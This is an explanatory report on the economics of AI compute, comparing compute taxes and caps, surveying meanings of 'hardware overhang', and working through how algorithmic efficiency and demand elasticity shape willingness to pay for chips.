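# Hardware overhang and the demand for AI compute: how better algorithms and deployment tools raise what buyers will pay, and what that means for taxes and caps

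## The argument and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence companies buy enormous amounts of compute, the computing work that specialised chips perform in data centres. They measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. A company's supply of compute limits the size of the models it can train, the number of experiments its researchers can run and the number of customers it can serve. A government that wanted to slow AI down might well start there, either by charging for each unit of compute (a compute tax) or by legally limiting how much a firm, a training run or the whole industry may use (a compute cap).

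Chips and methods keep improving while a restriction on AI compute is in force. A gap can therefore open between the compute that someone could quickly apply to AI and the compute that anyone does apply. This gap is called a hardware overhang, and the worry is that whoever lifts or breaks the restriction then makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities. One line of argument holds that a tax handles this better than a cap because AI firms will pay more for compute as the technology improves, and a tax lets them buy more while a cap does not.

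### The argument

This version of the argument comes from *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 Substack essay by felipecalerof. The author is unsure whether slowing AI is desirable now or ever will be, and asks how a government should do it if it had to. The essay proposes two main measures. The first is a yearly cap on the compute each company may use for research and development, with a progressive tax on use just below the cap. The second is a tax on AI deployment, which would rise with the system's capability and is meant to slow job losses.

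felipecalerof devotes only a few sentences of a long essay to willingness to pay (the most a buyer would give for one more unit). He or she expects companies to pay more for compute as algorithms advance and "better harnesses and deployment infrastructure" arrive. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries so that it can finish long tasks. Deployment or serving infrastructure is what lets chips produce output for users, such as software that processes many requests together. If companies will pay more, a given tax deters them less, so they use more compute and the overhang shrinks somewhat. A cap would constrain equally every company that had reached it, so on this view it would distort the market more. Elsewhere in the essay, felipecalerof calls this property of taxes a "pressure release valve" and acknowledges its drawback, which is that the tax restrains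 companies less over time.

There are two reasons to want the overhang to shrink. As it grows, reaching the forbidden level of capability gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can afford to do it. The reward for defecting also grows, because a defector gains a bigger jump in capability. Rising willingness to pay would gradually make a tax less restrictive, but in the essay's account it does harm when a temporary pause ends. Better algorithms raise the expected return on a training run, so more money goes into the first runs after the pause, and progress resumes abruptly and faster than before.

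Set out step by step, the argument has six premises:

1. Restraint leaves something unused: either chips that could be running AI, or better methods that lack the compute to exploit them.
2. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve more with the same compute, raises the value of a unit of compute.
3. Better harnesses and serving infrastructure raise it as well.
4. Under a tax, the higher value becomes more use, because some purchases that were not worth the taxed price now are.
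5. Under a cap, use cannot grow, so the higher value becomes scarcity rent, the amount by which the last permitted unit is worth more than it costs to supply.
6. The outcome under the tax is less distorting than the outcome under the cap.

The numbering is not in the essay, and the premise about scarcity rent is ordinary economics that felipecalerof leaves implicit.

### What companies use compute for

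The argument applies to compute in general, but the essay proposes taxing research and development separately from deployment, so it matters who buys compute and what they use it for.

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model. Research compute goes into everything that prepares for training, including small trial runs, tests of new ideas, the generation of artificial training data and models that the company never releases. Training and research together make up R&D compute, and training is the smaller part. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. felipecalerof uses a round figure of ten for the ratio of total R&D compute to final runs. That fits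 OpenAI, but the MiniMax estimate implies a ratio between four and five. Denain and Wu point out that research leaves chips idle more often than a big training run does, so research's share of the computation may be smaller than its share of the spending.

Information on the split between R&D and inference is patchier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relied on press reports for OpenAI's spending in 2024. For 2025, it combined press reports about Anthropic, which it calls somewhat speculative, with the prospectuses that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they listed their shares. Anthropic has since filed for a listing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, works out a split for the first half of 2026.

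| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use of its models | $2.4 billion for paying customers | Tom's Hardware |

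R&D is the larger item in every row, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about equal amounts of compute for R&D and inference in 2025.

A company will pay for inference roughly what its customers will pay for the output, while what it will pay for research and training depends on its guess about what a better model will earn later. The same chips often serve both purposes. In its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A tax on one use therefore gives a company a reason to move chips to another use, or to relabel what they are used for.

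### A demand curve, with lorries

The economics needed to judge the premises is simple enough to do with lorries. Suppose that firms in some region hire lorries by the day, and that a lorry costs £200 a day to supply however many the firms want. The keenest customer would pay almost £600 for a day's hire, the next a pound less, and so on down the line. The price P at which firms will hire Q lorries is then

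P = 600 − Q.

This is a demand curve, and its height at any point is the willingness to pay for one more lorry. At a price of £200, firms hire 400 lorries. No firm hires the 401st because it would be worth only £199 to them.

If the price rises to £300, hires fall to 300. Economists call this a movement along the curve, because only the price has changed. Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond, as the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by one per cent. Near £200, a one per cent cut (£2) raises hires from 400 to 402, or by half a per cent, so the elasticity there is 0.5.

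Now suppose engines improve, so that a lorry does more work in a day and every customer will pay £100 more for it. The curve shifts to P = 700 − Q, and at the old price of £200 firms hire 500. People who argue about compute taxes can misunderstand each other by confusing shifts of the curve with movements along it. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, briancalbrecht, a critic of such taxes, accepts that taxing a thing yields less of it than there would be without the tax, which is a movement along the curve. This is compatible with felipecalerof's claim that the curve keeps shifting outward, so that use under the tax can be higher next year than this year.

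Suppose the government restricts haulage before the engines improve, either with a tax of £100 per lorry per day or with a cap of 300 lorries. At first, both policies have the same effect on traffic.

| | Old engines | New engines |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 400 lorries | 500 lorries |
| Tax of £100 | 300 lorries, deadweight loss £5,000 a day | 400 lorries, deadweight loss £5,000 a day |
| Cap of 300 | 300 lorries, scarcity rent £100 each, deadweight loss £5,000 a day | 300 lorries, scarcity rent £200 each, deadweight loss £20,000 a day |

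Deadweight loss is the value of the trades that a restriction prevents, not counting any harm it avoids. With the old engines, both policies prevent 100 hires. Customers valued those hires at between £200 and £300, and each cost £200 to supply, so the average loss is £50 and the total is £5,000. The £30,000 a day that the tax raises is not part of the loss, because it moves from hirers to the treasury. With the new engines, the tax still prevents 100 hires in the same range of values, so its loss stays at £5,000. The cap now prevents 200 hires, worth on average £100 more than they cost to supply, for a total loss of £20,000. Demand at the going price rose by a quarter, but the loss under the cap quadrupled because the cap blocks more trades and the blocked trades are worth more on average.

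The example assumes that the 300 permits go to the 300 customers who value them most, which keeps the loss from the cap as small as possible. If officials allocate the permits by some other rule, a lorry may carry gravel while medicine waits, and the loss is larger. felipecalerof has this in mind when saying that a tax lets the most valuable uses of AI continue and prices out the others.

### What would settle each premise

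The changes in the number of lorries and the rent per lorry follow arithmetically from the shift in demand, as do premises 4 and 5, if three conditions hold. First, the government has to leave the tax rate and the cap unchanged. It could change them, and felipecalerof wants both to be adjustable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a cap on the capability of the models companies use to automate AI research, and that cap could rise over time. Second, the cap has to be below what firms want to use, or it has no effect on them. Third, suppliers have to be able to provide more. If the region had no spare lorries and could build none for a year, the new engines would raise what lorry owners could charge, and traffic under the tax would stay the same. Compute may be in that position for stretches of time. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a market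 in which "customer demand exceeds available compute".

The premises that better algorithms, harnesses and serving raise the value of compute (2 and 3) are partly true by definition, since an improvement means that a chip-hour does more work, but the size of the gain has to be measured. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (models working through tasks of many steps) at 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for compute. A unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, whether because of better software or because newer chips suit the job.

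The assumption that every customer would pay £100 more left out the question of what a buyer will pay for one more chip-hour. A quarry with a fixed tonnage to move might have needed 100 lorries. If the new engines let each lorry carry a quarter more in a day, the quarry needs only 80. It may value the first lorry more than before, but the hundredth is now worth nothing to it. Total demand for lorries rises only if cheaper haulage brings in enough new freight to offset the lower demand from quarries like this one. For compute, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that efficiency has risen but usage has risen faster, so total spending keeps climbing. That evidence covers one period, and the pattern may not hold in others.

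Premise 1, that restraint leaves compute or methods unused, is also a question of fact. felipecalerof raises two doubts about it in the essay's notes. First, the industry is already short of compute, so a restriction might not push demand below supply. Second, a restriction that lasted, say, five years would weaken demand for chips. Because chipmakers learn by producing in volume, this would also slow the hardware progress that feeds the overhang.

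The last premise, that the tax distorts less, depends on which harm the government wants to prevent. Suppose each lorry does £100 of damage to the roads, however many lorries are on them. With the old engines, both policies avoid £10,000 of damage a day at a cost of £5,000 in lost trade, a net gain of £5,000. With the new engines, the tax still produces a net gain of £5,000, but the cap avoids £20,000 of damage and loses £20,000 of trade, so its net gain is zero.

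Suppose instead that the roads are sound but the only route crosses a bridge that will collapse under more than 350 lorries a day. Under the same tax, traffic has grown from 300 lorries a day last year to 400, so the growth that counted in the tax's favour now brings the bridge down. For AI, felipecalerof likewise prefers caps where harm arrives suddenly past some threshold, as with catastrophic misuse, and taxes where it mounts gradually, as with unemployment. A tax has a further weakness if the buyers who will pay most are also the most dangerous. felipecalerof concedes that this could be true of companies using AI to speed up their own AI research, which the proposed tax on R&D compute is meant to slow.

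## What "hardware overhang" means

The argument's first premise is that restraint leaves something unused, and checking it requires deciding what counts as unused. Writers on AI have used "hardware overhang", "compute overhang" and "computing overhang" for at least four different things. A single event, such as the discovery of a better training method, can enlarge one of them and use up another. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about existing chips and still disagree about whether there is an overhang.

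### Hardware waiting for software

Early uses of the term come from a debate over whether cheap, fast computers would be enough to produce human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a forecast by several prominent researchers that human-level AI would exist before 2060, because they expected computers with more processing power than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades and somebody to write human-level software for them within another two decades.

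Anders Sandberg summarized their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post from the day after the two men's conference talk. In many fields they had found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

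Sandberg then compared two possible worlds. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on roughly the biggest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left over for a second copy, and any runaway improvement that follows can go only as fast as computing power grows. If software holds AI back, computers will keep improving for years after they are good enough to run a human-level system. Whoever finds the missing idea can then run many copies at once, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI would arrive more abruptly if it arrived late.

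Others soon took up the idea. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than it needed, with an internet full of other machines to take over. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom wrote that AIs could multiply across a "computing overhang" until they outnumbered people. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term most plainly as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them.

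Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, made the idea part of a case for fast progress beyond human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of online reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives his model as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Unused hardware keeps recalcitrance low, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. One participant in the discussion below the notes doubted that the machines would still be available, because if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers of weaker systems should have bought it already. Another suggested that a system might be unable to use some resource until its abilities jumped, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining.

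### Room to scale up

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, drew attention to what AI developers could afford to spend. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from that year on the forum LessWrong, put the cost of GPT-3's training compute at $5 million, with maybe $10 million more for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about another $20 billion on capital projects. Any of them could have spent $1 billion on a version a hundred times larger. The post warned that the ability to build far more powerful AI might have existed for some time without anyone noticing.

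Chips were a tighter limit than money. By the post's figures, the chips used for GPT-3 equalled about 1% of quarterly data-centre sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, so each company attempting a hundredfold increase would have needed a full quarter's sales. The author thought tech budgets could support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term, but that several companies attempting even a hundredfold increase could exhaust the chip supply.

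The author also expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months, but nine months later no company had announced one. A commenter on the post had suggested that Google's laboratories in particular might hold back because they did not believe scaling would work. This kind of overhang can exist without any law or treaty if the people with the money see no reason to spend it.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. It measures overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could carry out a 10²⁸ FLOP run within months, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

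A developer with enough chips for a much larger training run may not be able to use them all effectively. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that jumped straight to 10²⁸ FLOP would waste most of the added compute, and its author expects such a run to go better if the developer has done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. The number of available chips is therefore an upper limit on this kind of overhang.

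### Better software for the same machines

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post of August 2020, uses the term for a situation where there is enough compute but the algorithms are worse than they could be. The post tries to measure the shortfall in chess, where ratings make progress easy to follow. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its algorithms were simple by 2020 standards, and its strength came from 30 linked computers and 480 purpose-built chess chips. The post tries to work out how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with modern software.

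The modern software was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that search through possible moves without a neural network. The author limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game, to imitate a slower machine with the same thinking time. Stockfish then played 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs, whose known strength anchored the ratings. The author used old benchmarks to work out the processor speed each rating required, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and roughly when such a processor first went on sale.

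Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, used in ordinary desktop computers from 1994, delivers 70 MIPS. With the software of 2020, a desktop machine could have matched the champion three years before the supercomputer beat him. The author estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. If computing power doubles every 18 months, ten years of progress gives a factor of about 100, which matches only the lower end of that range, and a factor of 1,000 takes fifteen years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up by the same author, reported that Stockfish would still have rated about 3,000 on a typical desktop processor of 1997.

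The author thought the conversions might be off by 20% for compute and up to two years for dates, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. Memory is a more serious problem, because the test gave Stockfish one gigabyte, which the author conceded in the comments was almost unheard of on a 486. The gap also narrows on even older machines, since no program can do much with very little compute.

The author suggested that future algorithms would likewise get two or three orders of magnitude more out of present hardware. One board game is weak evidence for that, and the result gave less support for neural networks, which are the AI systems a compute tax or cap would affect. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and the author warned that some old machines might not run larger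 networks at all.

It is also unclear whether anyone in 1994 could have developed the better software. *Cruxes for overhang* mentions in a note that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at larger scale. If this is true of chess, programmers with 1994 computers could have closed only part of the ten-year gap.

### Factories, data and office work

Steve Newman uses "overhang" more broadly in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on why AI has advanced so fast since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. By 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital and ready for training.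 Most office work already happened on computers, where software could take it over.

Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. He also writes that it doubles every seven months, which would give a factor of only about 170 by the time of the essay. Growth may have been much faster in the early years.

On this view, an overhang is a stock of resources that industry can convert to AI, and AI is using it up. Newman reports the conventional wisdom that by 2030 AI will take most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, after which growth can no longer come from diverting factories. An overhang and a shortage can coexist, although the essay's title describes a move from one to the other. In 2026, for example, factories had plenty of capacity left to convert, but AI developers could not get more chips right away.

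### Abilities that users leave idle

The similar term "capability overhang" refers to what models can do rather than to the machines that run them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, instead compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI. A lawyer who uses a model only to correct spelling, when it could also compare two contracts, leaves a capability unused even if every chip in the data centre is busy.

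To estimate the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. This compares users with one another, and OpenAI admits that it does not measure how much the tools could do. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the figures do not show whether heavier use makes a company or a country more productive. OpenAI, which sells the service and wants people to use it more, also points to the 19% of active business users who have never tried its data analysis feature, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

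Capability overhang affects demand for hardware. If median subscribers used the models as heavily as those at the 95th percentile, they would need about seven times as many reasoning tokens, and OpenAI would have to provide the compute. Closing a capability overhang can therefore use up a hardware overhang.

### One case, several answers

Suppose the world has ten million chips suitable for AI. One million are training a single developer's new model, and the other nine million are rendering films and forecasting the weather. The developer could rent two million of those nine million within six months. Each copy of the finished model will need 1,000 chips to run. Factories make five million chips a year and could make fifteen million if they dropped other products. Researchers then discover a method that cuts the compute needed to train the model and to run it tenfold.

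| Kind of overhang | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware waiting for software | The world's chips could run 10,000 copies | They could run 100,000 copies |
| Room to scale up | 3 times the chips now in training | Still 3 times, or 30 times if the developer cuts its run to 100,000 chips |
| Better software for the same machines | At least tenfold, though nobody knows it | Only what further discoveries would add |
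| Factories, data and office work | 10 million extra chips a year, plus unused data and office work | The same |
| Capability overhang | Depends on what users do with the model | The same, if the model's abilities have not changed |

The discovery multiplies the first figure by ten and uses up a tenfold gap in the third row. Its effect on the developer's room to scale up depends on how the developer uses the saving. If it keeps training with a million chips, it gets a better model and has as much room as before. If a law forbids models more capable than the present one, the developer needs only 100,000 chips and can put the other 900,000 to use as soon as the law lapses. A law that limited the developer to a million chips would still keep it from using the same two million, but each of those could now do ten times as much.

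The number of copies depends on how many chips each one needs, an assumption that people seldom state. If the model had needed 50 million chips a copy under the old method and five million under the new one, the world's chips could run only two copies, with none left for other uses. AI Impacts describes this case, where the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare, as the alternative to a hardware overhang.

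### Enough hardware for which algorithm?

The chess result also illustrates a deeper objection to asking whether "enough" hardware exists, which is that the answer depends on the software. A 486 was enough to match Kasparov with Stockfish 8, but not with any program that existed in 1994. Even Stockfish 8 left room for improvement, since Stockfish 11 was about 150 rating points stronger at modern speeds by the time the measurement appeared. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware might be enough for human-level AI. In that case the world has had enough for a long time, but knowing this doesn't help anyone make a forecast or a decision. It would be more useful to know how much compute developers use and how much more they could use if they wanted to, and the world's total stock of chips is a poor guide to either.

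One answer is to ask how likely it is that researchers are one or two findable ideas away from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) on a much smaller compute budget than today's largest training runs. The question is vague, because even someone who knew every possible design for such a system would have to guess when researchers would find one. But governments and companies would still act differently if they thought the chance was 30% rather than 1%. A similar question, once the first AGI exists, is how much more intelligence the same training compute could yield after the system had helped to improve its own software.

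Another answer is to use a definition of overhang that assumes present methods. The best candidate is how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, because an outsider can at least estimate this from budgets and chip sales. This definition loses much of the term's original purpose, since Sandberg and Bostrom were interested in what would happen after human-level AI arrived. That matters little for judging taxes and caps on compute, because these policies act on what developers can buy and use now.

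### The meaning from here on

In this report, "hardware overhang" means the gap between the compute that people could quickly apply to AI training, research and inference and the compute they do apply. "Quickly" means within months, using chips that already exist or that factories are about to deliver. This definition extends the one in *Cruxes for overhang* beyond training. It has to include research because Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute spending.

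The case for including inference comes from a reader's comment below *Cruxes for overhang*. The commenter guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that the finished model runs on about eight. If so, the training chips could afterwards run 1,250 copies. The commenter adds that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so larger models widen the gap between the two. Part of Sandberg's worry about many copies therefore still holds, because a developer with enough hardware to train a system can also run many copies of it. A law that restricted only training would leave all of that hardware free for inference.

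The wider definition also changes which chips count as idle. In 2025 OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for R&D, according to Epoch AI, so it could have roughly doubled its R&D compute by no longer serving customers. That inference compute would count as room to scale up under a definition limited to R&D, but it adds nothing to the overhang under the wider one, because the chips were already running AI.

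A better algorithm does not by itself widen the gap measured in chips or FLOP. In the example, the developer could still hire two million chips after the discovery, but those chips could now do what twenty million could do before. The usual measure that includes this improvement is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. The gap in effective compute grows tenfold in the example, although nobody has made or idled any chips.

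## When better algorithms raise the demand for compute, and when they lower it

Suppose a firm runs a task on 1,000 chips, and researchers publish a method that needs only 500. The firm could give back half its chips. Or the task might now be cheap enough to sell to ten times as many customers, in which case the firm would need 5,000 chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better algorithms to a larger fleet of hardware. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a firm with better algorithms will keep buying chips or stop.

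felipecalerof's case for a tax depends on owners who go on buying. If better algorithms made a chip-hour less valuable, a cap would pinch less each year and a tax would have no growing demand to let through.

### The elasticity condition

Customers want the work that AI does, such as translating pages or fixing software, and they want compute only because the work requires it. Let A be efficiency, the amount of work that one unit of compute does. If a unit of compute costs p, a unit of work costs p/A. Assume for now that compute is the only cost and that the price elasticity of demand for the work, e, is the same at every price. Customers then buy

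W = k (p/A)^(−e)

units of work, where k reflects the size of the market. That much work takes W/A units of compute, so total purchases of compute are

C = k p^(−e) A^(e−1).

An algorithm that is A times as efficient divides the compute needed for each piece of work by A. It also makes the work cheaper, which multiplies the amount customers buy by A^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Purchases of compute therefore rise if e is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

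To find willingness to pay, hold C fixed and solve for the price at which buyers would take exactly that quantity:

p = (k/C)^(1/e) A^((e−1)/e).

The threshold is again 1. If an algorithm triples efficiency (A = 3), the results are:

| Elasticity of demand for the work | Compute bought at a fixed price | Willingness to pay at a fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 times the starting amount | 0.33 times the starting amount |
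| 1 | no change | no change |
| 2 | 3 times | 1.73 times |

What buyers will pay for a chip depends on how much work it does and how much the last piece of work is worth. Each chip now does three times as much work, but the same number of chips therefore supplies three times as much, so the last piece is worth less to whoever buys it. At an elasticity of 2, that value falls by a factor of 1.73, so the chip is worth 3/1.73, or 1.73 times what it was. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value falls by a factor of 9, so the chip is worth a third of what it was.

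Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. When the extra use outweighs the saving (here, when e is above 1), they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal.

A binding cap fixes the quantity of compute, so with an elasticity of 0.5 it would constrain buyers less as algorithms improved, which is the opposite of what felipecalerof expects.

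The lorry market had an elasticity of 0.5 at £200 a day. Suppose the new engines only let each lorry carry a quarter more, and customers care only about the haulage. The demand curve becomes P = 1.25(600 − 1.25Q). At £200, firms hire 352 lorries, down from 400. Under a cap of 300, the scarcity rent on the last lorry falls from £100 a day to about £81.

The assumption that compute is the only cost also matters. If a law firm pays a lawyer £90 to check every £10 worth of AI output, halving the compute needed cuts the total cost by only 5%. A saving that small would hardly change how much work the firm's clients buy, so the firm would probably buy less compute.

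### DeepSeek, larger training runs and wider access

The formula assumes that a better algorithm does the same work with less compute. In AI, a better algorithm may also make it possible to train a model that nobody could train before, and customers may want things from that model that they never wanted from earlier ones. In that case, k would grow along with A.

This possibility was central to an argument in early 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose model V3 and the reasoning model built on it, R1, had drawn wide attention. According to a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would now do more with less compute and buy fewer chips. Others, including Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied by invoking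 the Jevons paradox.

Epoch AI considered V3 less surprising than the reaction to it suggested, because it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) had already been falling about threefold a year. It also considered the Jevons paradox a poor guide, because no economic law makes efficiency increase consumption. It based its own prediction of higher spending mainly on two effects. The first is the performance effect, in which a better algorithm raises the performance a developer can expect from a training run of any given size, making large runs more lucrative. The second is the substitution effect, in which buyers who can get more and better AI for their money use it in place of other things, above all human labour.

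The essay distinguishes the performance effect from an "access effect", in which more people can afford to train a model of a given level. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 were a compressed record of the text processed so far, a new way to spread work evenly across parts of the network, and some parts that process every token. Epoch AI expected all three to improve performance even in training runs larger than any yet attempted, so they should produce a strong performance effect. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, mostly produces an access effect. It gives many people a cheap copy of existing abilities but does little to help anyone train a model more capable than the original.

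Distillation could still raise or lower demand for compute at the frontier. Developers have a reason to train expensive models because distilled models are copied from them, but they will earn less from a model that rivals can copy. Some methods that reduce the compute needed for inference also require more compute for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold if they use ten to a hundred times more to train it. A model that takes less compute to run may therefore have increased the total demand for chips.

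### When a larger run pays

Whether the performance effect leads developers to buy more compute depends on how earnings grow with the size of a training run. A developer chooses C to maximize V(AC) − pC, where V(AC) is what a model trained with effective compute AC will earn.

- If V grows as the square root of AC, the best C is proportional to A. Tripling efficiency triples the run, as in the case where e is 2.
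- If V grows as the logarithm of AC, so that each doubling adds the same amount of money, the best C does not depend on A at all. Here e is 1.
- If V approaches a ceiling and each doubling of AC halves the remaining distance, the best C falls to 0.58 times its old value when A triples. Here e is 0.5.

Even if its models improve steadily, a developer that gains a better algorithm will therefore pay for a bigger run only if its earnings grow faster than the logarithm of effective compute.

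*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the improvement but none on the earnings. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which models seem to gain a fixed number of points each time training compute doubles. If every point were worth the same amount of money, developers would be exactly at the threshold.

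But an extra point may be worth more near the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues also found that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, grows exponentially with the score. Their figures imply that task length grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.62. If earnings were proportional to task length, e would be about 2.6, well above the threshold. But earnings could easily rise faster or slower than task length. A model that can do a two-day job may be worth far more than two models that can each do a one-day job, or buyers may have few two-day jobs they would trust to a machine.

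Better algorithms may also sustain demand for compute by offsetting diminishing returns, since each further step in performance takes more compute than the last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that, for this reason, larger budgets alone cannot keep scaling worthwhile, and efficiency must also keep improving rapidly. If so, training runs might have stopped growing sooner without better algorithms.

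The effect on demand also depends on the type of improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, whoever adopts it has an extra reason to train at a large scale. Other changes, such as using a different method to adjust the network's weights, seemed to help equally at every scale.

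If a model earns money only by being ahead of its rivals, a method that every developer adopts doesn't change the ranking, so it gives none of them a reason to buy more compute. A private method does change the ranking, but a developer that is already far ahead may see little point in extending its lead. Both kinds of method seem to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared methods made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, yet some developers still needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability.

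The same paper attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. It finds that algorithmic efficiency matters more below the frontier, where it lowers the price of abilities that the leading models already have. These cheaper models bring in new customers, who add to the demand for inference compute. They also make access cheaper for people who want to misuse AI. A government that taxed or capped only the largest training runs would leave much of this inference demand unaffected.

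### Substitutes, complements and the wage bill

For the economy as a whole, Epoch AI analyses the question using the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. This is the percentage by which people increase their use of AI relative to other things when its relative price falls by one per cent. If it is above 1, AI takes a growing share of total spending as it gets cheaper, and Epoch AI calls it a gross substitute. If it is below 1, AI's share shrinks, and it is a gross complement. For a good that makes up a small share of total spending, the elasticity of substitution is almost the same as the price elasticity, so this condition is nearly the same as the one on e.

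The cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, according to figures from the economist William Nordhaus that the essay cites. Computers' share of American output rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay attributes the fall to saturated consumer markets. A person who owns a smartphone gets little from a second one, because nobody can use two at once.

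This history suggests that e is not constant. Someone who measured it in 1995 would have found that cheaper computing increased spending, but would have been wrong to expect the same over the following decade. The essay acknowledges that this could also happen with AI. If nearly everyone already had a good chatbot and AI could do little else, a method that halved the compute needed to run chatbots would mostly reduce the amount of compute in use.

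Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern because it could replace labour across much of the economy. When the essay appeared, wages made up about 60% of American output, while spending on all computing hardware made up about 0.6%. If AI could do every job, employers would be willing to spend as much on compute as they do on wages, a hundredfold increase even before any economic growth.

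Employers would pay at most the wage bill to have the existing work done, and they might pay less. Suppose a clerk costs £40,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work with £10,000 of compute. If chips are plentiful and suppliers compete, the employer pays £10,000. If a better algorithm then cuts the compute needed tenfold, the same work costs £1,000, and the employer spends less on compute unless it finds ten times as much clerical work worth doing. Spending would approach the wage bill only if compute stayed scarce or the amount of useful work grew enormously. A cap would keep compute scarce, so the hundredfold figure may be a better guide to how high scarcity rents could go under a cap than to how much employers would spend without one.

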